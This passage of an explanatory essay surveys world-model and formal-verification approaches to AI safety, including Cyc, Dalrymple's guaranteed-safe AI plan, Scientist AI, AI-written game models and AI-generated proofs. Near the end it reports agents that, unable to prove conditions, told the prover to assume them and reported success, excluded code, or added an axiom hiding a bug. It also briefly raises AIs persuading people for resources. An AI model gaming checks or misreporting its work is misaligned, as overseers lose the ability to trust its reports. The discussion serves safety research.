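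Lenat hoped that Cyc would eventually know enough to learn by reading, but this did not happen. Cyc did find commercial uses. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a project with the Cleveland Clinic in which Cyc was meant to find patients for clinical studies and explain why it chose each one. Liu concludes that Cyc failed and that there is no evidence of its general intelligence. The company's secrecy makes this hard to judge, but a system that had learned to read and reason broadly would probably have had more visible results.

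Even a more successful Cyc would have been a poor basis for a safety guarantee, because nearly all its rules are true only by default. Lenat and Marcus give the example of inferring that a person who sees their daughter take her first step is smiling. The inference uses rules with exceptions, such as "people love their children", so Lenat and Marcus call it a strong argument, not a proof. They say Cyc often produces arguments a hundred steps long. If each step holds 99% of the time and the exceptions are independent, all hundred steps hold only 37% of the time.

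Cyc also can't find everything that follows from its rules. Its general theorem prover, which could in principle derive any consequence, ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row, and the team switched it off. Cyc now relies on over 1,100 faster, specialised methods. It can show every step and source behind a conclusion, which is useful to an auditor. But its rules may imply that an action is harmful even when Cyc finds no argument that it is.

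### Letting an algorithm find the facts

Mayer accepts the other side of the dilemma and wants to write an algorithm that builds the world model. Mayer argues that people who understood the algorithm could restrict what it builds, much as programmers make code easier to follow by banning "goto" commands, which jump from one part of a program to another. They might, for example, have the algorithm keep only the concepts a task needs and leave out human psychology.

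Byrnes replies that an algorithm able to learn about cars by watching a street will also learn about people. That knowledge would be useful even to a system looking for the best way to design a solar cell, because it could help the system persuade people to provide more resources. Byrnes also points out that machine learning already has the structure Mayer wants. People wrote the code that performs gradient descent and runs the network, and they understand it. Only what the network has learned is obscure. This objection is serious because it means Mayer's design would be transparent mainly where current systems already are.

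A compromise is to write the laws by hand and let a search fill in the state of the world. *The optimizer won't just guess your intended semantics* explains how this can fail. Suppose programmers write a simulation of quantum chemistry and search for a starting arrangement of atoms that reproduces their observations. They hope to find diamonds by looking for carbon atoms in the right arrangement. But the search may find atoms arranged into a computer that runs a more efficient model of the world and outputs its predictions. The simulated atoms would still obey the laws of chemistry but would not represent the atoms in the real world.

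The same thing can happen in the leaking water tank. Groundwater seeps in at 0.1 units per step, but the engineers' equation omits the leak. Suppose a program uses this equation to work out the demand from the recorded levels. When nobody draws water, the level still rises by 0.1, so the program sets the demand to −0.1. The variable called "demand" now means demand minus seepage. If the engineers require demand to be zero or more, the program can't fit the data at those times, which tells them that the equation is missing something.

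Restrictions can therefore help if they rule out the unintended solutions. They succeeded in convolutional networks, which are image networks that must treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears. The author thinks a world model whose parts have reliable meanings is possible too, but that building one will take far more than defining a structure and naming its parts.

### What a label adds

John Wentworth goes further and doubts that names make even a small model interpretable. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc* discusses a well-known diagram in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make a sidewalk wet and therefore slippery. Arrows show which variables influence which, and each variable has its own table of probabilities.

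Suppose the chance of rain is 20%, the chance that the sprinkler is on is 30%, the two are independent, and the sidewalk is wet if either happens. The sidewalk is then wet 44% of the time, and when it is wet, the chance that it has rained is 0.20/0.44, or 45%. If we rename "rain" as "cool bedroom", "sprinkler" as "exercise" and "wet" as "slept well", the calculation is the same, but the answer is now the chance that the bedroom was cool given that someone slept well. The mathematics doesn't depend on the names, so a variable called "rain" may have no more to do with rain than an unnamed neuron does. Wentworth adds that names can mislead people into thinking they understand a model, whereas a neural network at least looks as hard to understand as it is.

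Byrnes agrees with the main point but thinks the title is too strong, because interpretability also depends on a model's size. Suppose a problem takes $N$ unlabelled numbers to solve with deep learning and $M$ with a more structured model. If $M$ is 5 and $N$ is 5,000, the structured model is easier to interpret. If $M$ is a trillion and $N$ is a quadrillion, the ratio is the same but people can't read either model. Byrnes expects a structured model of everything a very capable AI knows to be too large for people to read.

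Other commenters defended structure. One pointed out that researchers would consider it great progress to discover that a neural network was doing a standard probability calculation on a huge diagram, even if they couldn't read the diagram. Someone who uses the diagram directly knows from the start that this is the calculation. Wentworth partly accepted the point. Another commenter observed that a person could also design a neural network by hand and give every neuron a meaning, so it is learning that makes networks obscure.

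A commenter who works on probabilistic programming (writing models as programs that make random choices) gave examples of large models that people understand: the Unity game engine, Pixar's RenderMan, which simulates light, and the GLEaMviz version of the epidemic simulator. No single person understands the whole of any of these models, but people built them and can improve them. Byrnes doubts that people could do the same with a model of everything. It might be a billion times more complicated, and many of its parts, such as the intuitions a physicist uses to think about mathematics, would have no obvious names.

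The way GLEAM's variables are connected to data suggests a better answer to Wentworth than the model's size does. The variable for air passengers between two cities refers to passengers because the program loads its value from airline records, and anyone can check it against those records. The name is only a reminder of that connection. The variable for infectious people in a city has a weaker connection to data, because many infected people never take a test and the model has to estimate their number. Wentworth is right that a name is not evidence of what a variable refers to. But people who write a model by hand usually decide how to measure a variable when they add it, which a learning algorithm doesn't do for its unnamed entities.

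### People as a set of possible behaviours

Byrnes also doubts that proofs will help much with very capable AI, because nobody can put the real world into a proof system. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by arguing that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI system could be seriously dangerous only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would suggest that accurate enough models are possible. That may be true, but such a model could be a table of weights that nobody can read.

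They accept that this is a real problem for modelling people, since a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. Their solution is to specify a set $B$ of behaviours that people might show, usually without probabilities, rather than predict what people will do. The verifier then has to show that the system is safe for every behaviour in $B$. Computer scientists call this nondeterminism. The proof for the warehouse cart already used it by allowing a person to walk in any direction at up to 1.5 metres per second. Engineers can also use precise models for machinery and sensors, and nondeterministic ones only for people.

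Cleaveland and colleagues did this for pilots. Earlier models of ACAS X assumed that the other aircraft, called the intruder, flies in a straight line. Theirs let the intruder change its vertical speed and, in one model, its horizontal direction too. They then identified conditions under which the pilot who receives the advice always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision. The proof covers mistakes by the intruder's pilot, who is not trying to crash but may be confused.

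They had to limit the intruder's vertical acceleration to $c$. Suppose one aircraft accelerates upwards at 8 feet per second each second and the intruder follows it at $c$. Ignoring reaction times and limits on climbing speed, the gap after $t$ seconds is $\tfrac12(8-c)t^2$ feet. The gap takes 5 seconds to reach 100 feet if $c$ is 0, about 7 seconds if $c$ is 4 and about 14 seconds if $c$ is 7. If $c$ is 8 or more, the gap never opens, and no proof is possible.

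For the cart, a wider set of behaviours means a lower safe speed. As before, the cart starts braking within 0.1 seconds of seeing someone and slows by 2 metres per second each second. If it is travelling at speed $s$ and sees a person at distance $D$ who can move at speed $v$, it is certain to stop in time only if

$$0.1s + \frac{s^2}{4} + v\left(0.1 + \frac{s}{2}\right) < D$$

The first two terms are the distance the cart travels, and the third is the distance the person can cover before it stops.

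| What the model allows people to do | Highest safe speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Walk at up to 1.5 m/s, in view from 3 metres away | 2 (the cart's top speed) |
| Run at up to 3 m/s, in view from 3 metres away | 1.38 |
| Run at up to 6 m/s, in view from 3 metres away | 0.73 |
| Walk out from behind a shelf 0.5 metres away | 0.37 |
| Walk out from behind a shelf 0.15 metres away | None |

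In the last case, the person can reach the cart before it starts braking, so the verifier rejects every speed. The model has some basis, since people do step out from behind shelves, but a cart that follows it can't enter a narrow aisle. Nothing in the set allows the verifier to treat this case as unlikely.

The warehouse could put up a rail that keeps people half a metre from the cart's path, which would justify removing the last behaviour from the set. Or the engineers could use probabilities. If a person steps out at the wrong moment once in 100,000 passes, and the specification allows one collision in 10,000, the cart may drive. But someone has to justify the 1 in 100,000 figure. If the evidence shows only that the rate is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, a cautious verifier has to use 1 in 1,000, and the cart can't enter the aisle. Worden expects broad uncertainty about people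 to make AI systems more conservative in this way.

The problem is much worse for a system that talks to people. Suppose the specification is that no user comes to harm, and the model allows users to do anything after reading a message. The verifier then has to reject every message, even "hello", and silence too, because some possible response to each harms the user. For the verifier to approve anything, the engineers would have to rule out some responses to some messages, and nobody knows a limit on how people respond to words that is as dependable as the limit on how fast an aircraft can climb.

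## Having AI systems write the world model

People had to write Cyc's rules by hand. A language model can write a rule in seconds, and it has learned much of the common sense that Cyc's team had to spell out. Several researchers therefore propose that AI systems write the world model in a form that people can read. They disagree about whether the AI should produce a formal model for use in proofs, the readable code of a finished system, the shortest possible description of a huge dataset, or many competing theories with a probability for each.

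### A formal model with many scales

The most ambitious proposal comes from David Dalrymple (davidad), lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Kolly and Segerie explain in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* that the proposal assumes nobody will manage to reverse-engineer an arbitrary trained network, and that building an understandable world model piece by piece would be easier.

Language models with close to human-level general ability would turn scientific knowledge into a formal model that covers many scales. For a robot in a room, the model would normally leave out molecules. If the robot carries out a chemistry experiment, the model would include the laws of chemistry so that a verifier could rule out an explosion. People would check the model line by line, using software that records every change and who approved it. Other language models would help people express what they want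 to avoid, such as raising anyone's chance of dying, and would look for situations that satisfy all the stated rules but that people would hate.

Developers would then train a new policy inside the model by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error to earn a reward. A verifier would try to prove limits on how badly the policy can break the rules. If the verifier succeeds, the policy would direct smaller agents trained for single tasks, such as writing a program or moving a robot's arm.

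Because scientists disagree, the result would be a set of models, and the proof would use the most pessimistic one. If three acceptable models put the chance of a disaster at 0.01%, 0.1% and 2%, the proof has to use 2%, so nobody has to decide how likely each model is. The plan takes the mathematics for this from infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how to make decisions under uncertainty that a single probability can't express.

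The plan depends on four hypotheses:

- People and AI systems can build a simulation accurate enough that a policy verified in it also behaves properly in reality, yet cheap enough to train a policy on. Dalrymple thinks this would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider.
- A list of fairly crude rules is enough to prevent serious harm. Someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels.
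- Verification tools can prove bounds on how well the policy keeps to those rules.
- Developers can train policies that stop when their time is up, for example by making the reward negative after a deadline.

The time limits matter because Dalrymple expects crude rules to keep people safe for a few weeks, but not for decades. Dalrymple also thinks the model can leave out physics below quantum chemistry, since a verified policy would be too cautious to interfere with a particle accelerator. That works only if the model represents the accelerator as something to avoid.

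Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme to pursue these ideas, with Dalrymple as its director. The programme originally aimed to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would use scientific world models and proofs to reduce the risks from other AI agents. Some teams would build a language for formal models and a way to check proofs. Others would use AI to help experts write the models and to train verifiable systems, and a third group would test the results in real applications.

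In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the part of its Safeguarded AI programme that covered AI-written models and put more into the programme's tools. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that general-purpose AI was improving so fast that the agency no longer saw much point in paying for specialised systems to use those tools. The revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* describes an open-source toolkit with which fleets of AI agents would produce formally verified work. As evidence that agents are ready for this, it cites Claude Opus 4.6, which on its own rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, a job estimated to take a human engineer 2 to 17 weeks. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has since moved its applications towards cybersecurity and still has to turn its tools into open, usable infrastructure. Dalrymple is now its technical adviser.

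The new focus on cybersecurity makes sense for the tools but will provide little evidence about the first hypothesis. Cybersecurity mostly requires modelling software, whose code already determines what it does. There is no such code for a hospital or a power market, and nobody yet knows whether AI systems can write a good enough model of either.

### Readable code through reviewed changes

In 2024, Segerie and Gédéon proposed a less demanding plan called constructability, which requires readable code but not proofs. A powerful AI would stay inside a laboratory and write a complete AI system as ordinary code. It would submit each addition or correction as a pull request, which reviewers could read and test before accepting or rejecting it. Only the reviewed program would leave the laboratory. A household robot might have one function for washing dishes and another for walking the dog, and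 reviewers could delete any skill they thought dangerous. The code would include both the policy and any world model it needs.

Segerie and Gédéon point out that programs can improve a great deal without becoming unmanageable. Between versions 1 and 10, the chess program Stockfish rose from 2,748 to 3,528 on the standard rating scale, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. But in 2020 Stockfish's developers added a small neural network to judge positions, and they have since removed the handwritten rules that used to do this.

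The researchers tried the idea on photographs of flowers. Claude drafted lists of the parts of various objects. For flowers, the researchers settled on a simple hierarchy in which a flower has a head, leaves and a stem, and the head has petals around a disk. They cut photographs into segments and trained a tiny network to recognise each part. A further 25 weights combined the petal and disk signals into a flower-head detector that was right 85% of the time. The leaf and stem detectors had 960 weights each and were right about 90% of the time.

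The complete system was 76% accurate at telling flowers from other images, on a test set where guessing would score 50%. An ordinary network with 1,000 weights reached 92%. The readable system made three times as many errors, even though its leaf and stem detectors alone had almost twice as many weights.

Using separate parts had the advantages the researchers hoped for. When the system misjudged an image, they could see that the disk detector was at fault. They also replaced the petal detector with one from a different training run, and the accuracy hardly changed. But the AI did much less than the plan requires. Language models sorted the image segments so unreliably that the researchers did it by hand, though current models would probably do better. In addition, the detectors were trained networks rather than code. So the prototype shows that people can assemble a recogniser from replaceable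 parts, but it doesn't show that an AI can write one.

### The shortest description of the data

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis (2025) wants to obtain a readable world model by compression. A compressor saves space by storing each regularity once, so a good enough one has to discover the regularities. Suppose a log of the water tank contains 1,000 water levels of 10 bits each, along with the inflows and the demand. Storing the levels separately takes 10,000 bits. A compressor could instead store the first level and the rule `x = x + u - d`, whose 13 characters take 104 bits. If the tank leaks, this rule gives the wrong levels, and the compressor has to store corrections. Adding ` - 0.1` to the rule takes another 48 bits and makes the corrections unnecessary. The shortest description therefore includes the leak, even if nobody suspected it.

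Ruthenis would measure the length of a description in a language people can read, such as Python. Neural networks then make the description long, because every weight counts towards the total. A network with 1,000 weights of 16 bits each would take up more space than the uncompressed log. If the best description uses concepts unknown to people, the compressor must first define them in Python, and Ruthenis expects the shortest definitions to proceed in small steps that a reader can follow. Understanding the result would be like learning a huge codebase and a new physics textbook together.

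The evidence for such a structure is that people can think about the world at all. Human working memory is small, yet biologists can understand a body in terms of organs, tissues and cells. Ruthenis infers that the world itself divides into levels, each simple given the levels around it.

But a short program is not always easy to read. For example, a reader needed some algebra to find the position and velocity in the program that MIPS extracted for a falling object. Ruthenis expects such problems and hopes that practical adjustments will reduce them.

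The agenda has no experiments comparable to the flower prototype. Ruthenis considers the theory well developed for one subproblem, learning a high-level concept from many examples of its low-level parts. Recognising the same concept when it appears in different parts still lacks a formal definition. Work has barely begun on how to divide raw data into suitable sets of examples. Ruthenis's optimistic estimate for the whole agenda is three to five years.

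### Many theories with a probability for each

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain and predict but have no goals of its own. One part would generate theories that could explain the data, and another would answer questions by taking all the plausible theories into account. Ideally, each theory would describe causes explicitly, in a form people can read.

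The leaking tank shows why keeping only the most probable theory can be dangerous. Suppose engineers start with a 1% probability that a leak is adding 0.1 units to the tank per step. They measure the level at night, when the valve is shut and nobody draws water. Each measured change has a random error of about 0.1, and the measured rises average 0.1, so each measurement multiplies the odds of a leak by 1.65 on average. After 9 measurements, the probability of a leak is 48%. A system that keeps only the most probable theory would still assume there is no leak and let the tank fill to the top, while one that keeps both theories would report a 48% chance of overflow. After 20 measurements, the probability of a leak is above 99%.

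Scientist AI could therefore act as a gate for other AI systems. Real problems have too many possible theories to list, so Bengio and colleagues would train a neural network to generate theories in proportion to their probability. The accuracy of the answers depends on how well the network approximates those probabilities. If it never generates the theory that the tank leaks, the estimated risk won't account for a leak.

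### Laws for a survival game

Most experiments with AI-written world models use games, because researchers can compare the model with the game's actual rules. In 2024, Tang, Key and Ellis introduced WorldCoder, a system in which a language model writes a Python program to predict what each action will do, then revises the program when a prediction fails. A planner uses the program to choose actions. WorldCoder worked on simple grid puzzles, but it needed a list of named objects to start from, and the puzzles involved little randomness.

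Khan, Prasad and colleagues (2025), in *One Life to Learn*, tried a more complicated game with random events. Their system, OneLife, learns the rules of Crafter, in which a player gathers materials, makes tools and fights zombies. A language model plays the game once, with no aim except to discover as many rules as possible. A language model then proposes many small laws to explain what happened, each with a condition and an effect. In shortened form, the law for mining stone is:

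```
def precondition(state, action):
    return (action == "Do" and facing(state) == "stone"
            and has_pickaxe(state))

def effect(state):
    state.inventory.stone += 1
    replace_facing_tile(state, "grass")
```

Anyone who knows Crafter can follow this code and find a mistake in it. Mined stone leaves a path in the game, not grass.

Some laws contradict each other. One law has skeletons standing still, for example, while another has them moving at random. OneLife gives each law $i$ a weight $\theta_i$ and calculates the probability of an outcome $v$ as

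$$p(v) \propto \prod_i \phi_i(v)^{\theta_i}$$

where $\phi_i(v)$ is the probability that law $i$ gives to the outcome. Suppose a single law gives an 80% chance that a zombie moves left, 10% that it stays and 10% that it moves right. With a weight of 1, the prediction stays the same. With a weight of 0.5, the chance of moving left falls to 59%. A gradient-based method chooses the weights that best fit the recorded game, but each weight belongs to a law that people can read.

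To test OneLife, the researchers mixed the true next state of the game with false ones that break the rules, such as one in which a character has teleported. OneLife ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing and 10.8% for an earlier method of setting the weights, applied to the same kind of laws. It beat the earlier method in 16 of 23 scenarios. When OneLife generated the next state itself, its answer needed about nine corrections out of roughly 150 recorded values.

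OneLife also ranked two plans correctly in all three planning tests. In one, a player who makes a sword before fighting two zombies does damage at a rate of 2.0, compared with 1.0 for a player who attacks at once. OneLife predicted 2.03 and 1.67. Those predictions are good enough for choosing between the plans, but a safety bound based on them would be badly wrong, because they overestimate the worse plan's damage rate by two-thirds.

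### One pass through the loop

ARC-AGI-3 is a 2026 benchmark of games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover the objects, the rules and the goal. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system in which language models learn these games by writing code.

In the game ft09, clicking a tile changes it to the next colour in a fixed order, and the player has to give each tile the colour indicated by the squares next to it. The system starts by observing. A parser, which the language model also writes, turns the picture into a list of tiles and colours. The language model then writes a function that predicts the effect of a click. A simplified version for the early levels might look like this:

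```
def next_colours(colours, clicked):
    changed = {clicked}
    return {tile: advance(c) if tile in changed else c
            for tile, c in colours.items()}
```

The system predicts the colours that each click will produce and compares them with the next picture. On level 6, a click also changes the tile above. The prediction fails, so the system abandons its plan, collects a few more examples and asks the language model for a revision. Simply adding the tile above to `changed` would not work. The system reruns each new program on every recorded move, and this rule would fail on early levels where only the clicked tile changed. The revision has to identify the affected tiles from the layout:

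```
    changed = {clicked} | linked_tiles(clicked, layout)
```

Once the program reproduces the whole record, a planner searches for clicks that the program predicts will finish the level. The system moves on to the next level if the plan works, and otherwise the failed prediction becomes another example for the next revision.

The system also has to choose actions when it hasn't identified the goal. It counts the effects of each action on each type of object. Suppose it tries to move the player right ten times, and the player moves six times and stays put four times. These games have no randomness, so the mixed result means the program is missing a cause. If the language model suggests checking for a wall, the counts separate into six successes in the open and four failures at a wall. The system then chooses actions whose effects are still mixed or have rarely been tested.

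Using Claude Opus 4.8, the system completed 20 of the 25 public games with this record of uncertainty and 12 without it. In the nine games where the results differed, the full system saw 920 distinct effects, while the version without the record saw 449. That version's code still accounted for 96% of the effects it saw, so it failed mainly because it never discovered the important ones.

ARC-AGI-3 scores are based on how many actions a system takes compared with people playing for the first time. OPINE-World scored 78.4% with Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 1.5% alone, and 84.3% with GPT-5.5, which scored 0.5% alone.

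### Rules that fit the record but fail elsewhere

A program that reproduces every recorded move can still be wrong about new ones. In the game g50t, a pressure plate opens a gate. The notes from one run show that the language model first concluded that the gate stays open. On level 5, a second press closed it. Nobody had pressed the plate twice under the same conditions on levels 2 and 3, so the record from those levels fitted both a gate that stays open and one that closes on a second press. But a reader of the code can at least see which rule it uses and think of testing that rule by pressing the plate again.

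Courtis and colleagues measured how often this kind of mistake matters. They gave the language model the same 757 recorded actions of g50t in five runs and tested the resulting programs on situations from random play. On average, the programs' predictions of the next state were exactly right 83.9% of the time. If the errors were independent, a ten-step prediction would be entirely correct only 17% of the time. The programs' accuracy is impressive for a game whose rules the language model had to discover, but it is far below what a verifier would need.

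Capable agents may not need to write a full model. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) compared agents that had to maintain a program of the game's rules with agents that had to maintain only a text description. All of them could write temporary scripts. With GPT-5.5 at its high setting, agents that kept only text scored 58.9%, those that also kept a program scored 51.2%, and those that also simplified the program and tested it against the whole record scored 65.6%.

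With GPT-5.6 Sol at its maximum setting, the text-only agents completed all 183 public levels in 10,111 actions, compared with 17,135 for people. Agents with a tested program took 7,758 actions but used more than three times as much computation, by Rodionov's measure. GPT-5.6 Sol was released after the games, so it may have learned something about them in training. Even so, developers who care only about results may soon have little reason to build an explicit model. The main reason to build one would then be that a guarantee requires it.

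### Whether the code stays readable

The programs for g50t averaged 1,004 lines and 61 functions, which one programmer could study in a few days. But g50t has only seven levels, and about a quarter of the program changed with each new level. A reader who understood the model at level 3 would have had to relearn a lot by level 5.

How the code is organised matters more than how long it is. Courtis and colleagues compared their usual programs with ones that had to put all the rules in a single function. The single-function programs were slightly shorter, but their most complicated function had an average of 257 independent routes through it, compared with 38 in the usual programs. When the researchers changed the direction in which the game's doors slide, the language model edited about 5 lines to repair the usual programs, but edited 314 lines of the single-function programs.

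Dividing the code strictly by type of object did not solve the problem, because many effects involve several objects at once and don't belong to any one type. Programs divided this way needed 230 changed lines for the same repair and predicted new situations less accurately. The best programs kept a separate record for each object but used shared functions for interactions between objects.

Written notes also help. OPINE-World keeps a description of the game in ordinary language, including rejected explanations and unsettled questions. Without these notes, the programs shrank to 709 lines but predicted only 66.9% of new situations exactly, which is a small warning against judging a model by its length. But Rodionov found that regularly asking agents to replace special cases with general rules raised their scores in three of four comparisons, so readability and performance don't have to conflict,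 at least in programs of about a thousand lines.

### From games to the open world

These games are much easier to model than a warehouse. OneLife receives the complete state of Crafter with every object named, so it doesn't have to identify a zombie from its shape. OPINE-World has to find the objects itself, but its input is a picture of 4,096 cells with exact colours. A warehouse camera produces millions of noisy values, and shelves block its view of some of what matters.

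ARC-AGI-3 games also follow fixed rules without chance, so a single failed prediction proves that the program is wrong. In the leaking tank example, by contrast, the engineers needed about 20 noisy measurements to be sure of a simple leak. Courtis and colleagues say that handling chance or continuous quantities would require substantial changes to their system. OneLife handles chance, but much less accurately.

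The greatest difference may be in how the systems learn. OPINE-World tests its model by carrying out a plan and checking whether it works, and it can restart the level if the plan ends the game. Nobody can let a warehouse cart hit a person to find out that its model omits people who step out from behind shelves. Simulations would help only if their builders had already included that danger.

Dalrymple's plan would avoid some of this by drawing on existing science instead of starting from nothing. The games therefore test only part of what the plan requires. They provide good evidence that a language model can write code that fits observations and repair it when it doesn't, but almost none about whether it can combine chemistry, engineering and human behaviour into one consistent model, or notice what all three leave out.

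### Where gradient descent remains

In nearly all this work, the AI that writes the world model is a trained network, because searching for programs directly is impractical. A program of 300 characters, with 50 possible symbols for each, has about $10^{510}$ possible versions, most of which don't run. Gradient descent can improve a network through many small changes, but a small change to a program usually breaks it. A trained language model avoids most of the search because it has learned what useful programs look like. Ruthenis argues that when researchers tried to learn symbolic models directly, making the space of models easier to search led them to something close to neural networks. The compression process may therefore use neural networks too, as long as its output is symbolic.

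The author doesn't have to be part of the system that people use. Once a language model has written the equation for the water tank, the filter can run without it, and the proof that the tank never overflows is the same as if a plumber had written the equation. The proposals differ in how many trained networks remain:

| Proposal | What the AI author produces | Trained networks in the finished system |
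|---|---|---|
| Dalrymple's plan | A formal world model | The policy and the smaller agents it directs |
| Constructability | Readable code for the whole system | Ideally none, but small ones for tasks such as recognising petals |
| Ruthenis's agenda | A symbolic world model | None in the model itself |
| Scientist AI | Theories and their probabilities | The networks that generate theories and answer questions |

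In Dalrymple's plan, the verifier examines the remaining networks, and the guarantee is meant to hold without anyone interpreting them. Scientist AI depends more on its networks, because they calculate the probability of harm each time another system proposes an action. Someone could read the theories these networks generate and still not know whether the networks had missed an important one.

A language model that writes a world model still influences it after being removed from the finished system. It chose the variables, the rules and the level of detail, and gradient descent shaped those choices in ways that nobody can read from the language model's weights.

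## Checking a world model that an AI system wrote

If people can check the world model that an AI system wrote, they don't have to read the system's weights. For the water tank, they need to check that the program that calculates the next water level does what its formal description requires, that the policy and its filter keep the level at 10 or below inside the model, and that the model matches the actual tank.

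A proof checker can check proofs that the code meets its description and that the policy meets its specification, no matter who wrote them. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right without trusting the person who found it. Similarly, each step of a formal proof has to follow by a fixed rule from earlier steps or stated assumptions. The checker rejects the proof if any step doesn't, so a deceptive AI gains nothing by writing a false proof.

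In the leaking tank example, no proof can show whether the model matches the tank, because the proof assumes the equation for the water level.

### What AI systems can prove

AI systems have become very good at finding proofs. For example, one of OpenAI's models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Their ability to work with verified software matters more here, because a world model written as code is software.

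*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes using Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Its kernel, the core program that manages memory, files and running programs, has 6,657 lines. The agents wrote nearly 1.3 million lines of definitions and proofs for the proof checker Rocq, and other tools generated about 330,000 more. The project took 102 days and uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One theorem is that if a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. This holds however eight processor cores interleave their work, and even if the power is cut at any moment. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy the theorem.

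The two researchers planned the proof in detail, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. They found the agents effective at proofs but "not at all good" at introducing suitable abstractions. For the file system, the agents reasoned about raw disk blocks until the researchers made them define files and directories. This weakness is worrying if AI systems are to write world models, because writing a world model mostly consists of choosing what to represent.

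Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes agents that wrote security software, including encryption and secure messaging. Automatic provers confirmed 49,280 separate conditions about 77,700 lines of code, a small part of which people had written. One component took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks of a junior developer's work on a similar one. For most of the software, though, the proofs show only that certain errors, such as reading outside a block of memory, can't occur. Only a few components have proofs that the code computes the right result.

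*AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (Hickey, 2026) describes how, in five weeks, Hickey directed agents that produced everything from application code down to a processor design sent for manufacture. Nobody reviewed the proofs, and Hickey focused on the statements and designs.

Benchmarks give a better idea of how reliable this is. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 43 software projects with a total of 2,705 specifications, and 90 minutes per project to write the code and prove it correct. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications and finished 27 projects. If its failures had been independent, it would have had about a 1 in 5,000 chance of finishing a project with the average of 63 specifications. Instead, the failures clustered in projects where the agent had missed a few shared invariants. There were ten projects that no agent finished.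 OpenAI has since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what is possible now.

### When a correct proof certifies the wrong thing

A proof can be valid without establishing the property that matters. Late in the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished. It replied that the theorem about surviving crashes was vacuous. The theorem assumed that after every power cut the computer restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk, so nothing that happened before the cut could matter. The proof therefore did not show whether saved files would survive. An agent had already recorded the problem as one bullet point in a long design document, which the researchers had not read in full.

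Specifications can also be too weak. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, give the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. If the specification requires only that the answer is not negative, a program that returns 0 for the list 5, 3, 7 passes. When they reproduced an earlier method for generating verified code, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs on a standard set of tasks, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no condition on their output. Their own system requires every program to refer to a separate specification, but 11% of the verified programs still failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 15% on another.

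A specification may also leave out something that everyone takes for granted. *AxDafny* (2026) reports a system that verified its solutions to 52 of 100 medium-difficulty programming problems. The specifications did not cover speed. Only 6 of the 52 solutions passed the original tests, because 44 were too slow and 2 used too much memory.

Mathematical statements have the same problem. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a suitable set, such as the numbers from 0 to 1, reaches a highest value somewhere. One flawed version is false because it allows the set to be empty. Another requires only that for every point there is some point where the function is at least as high, which is always true because that can be the same point.

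*Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audits five collections of Lean problems and their variants and reports 398 defects that a computer could confirm, including theorems whose assumptions contradict one another. Anything follows from contradictory assumptions, so such a theorem is easy to prove but worthless. Some errors come from Lean's conventions. For example, subtraction on Lean's natural numbers never goes below 0, so 2 − 3 equals 0. Suppose an AI author uses natural numbers for the water tank's level, and users try to draw 3 units when the tank holds only 2. The model sets the new level to 0 and doesn't record the missing unit. A specification that the level never falls below zero is then true for every policy, including one that never adds water.

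Human review doesn't reliably catch such errors. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) reports that one benchmark's experts accepted a formal statement that is marked as defective in another expert-curated benchmark. AI systems also struggle to write specifications. *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) finds that specification quality remains a bottleneck when a model writes its own. In *From Natural Language to Verified C* (2026), an AI system succeeded on 80% of tasks when the descriptions already named the functions and data, but on 44.5% of tasks from a more ordinary collection.

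Agents also sometimes weaken the claim they were asked to prove when they can't prove it. When one of Philipp's agents failed to prove some conditions, it told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent excluded code from the proof instead. An agent working on xv6 changed the xv6 kernel and added an axiom, which hid a bug the agent hadn't noticed. The checking software can also have bugs. Before version 4.20.0, a bug in Lean let one command report success without a full check by Lean's own kernel, and at least three published AI proofs relied on it. Auditors should therefore run an up-to-date checker themselves and list every axiom behind the main theorem.

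Some tools can find flawed specifications automatically. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that no program could meet a specification, which exposed several errors the researchers had missed. Testers can find a specification that is too weak by checking whether it accepts wrong answers. This works for a task like finding the largest number in a list, where wrong answers are easy to write, but it is harder for a requirement like "no patient comes to harm".

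### How long an audit takes

At 200 lines an hour, one person would need about 8,000 hours to read all the Rocq code for xv6. Since the checker checks the proofs, people need to read only the definitions that give the main theorem its meaning. These come to 4,627 lines plus a 21,212-line description of the processor, or about 129 hours of reading. That amount of reading is manageable, though the text is almost four times as long as the kernel. Other projects can also use the processor description.

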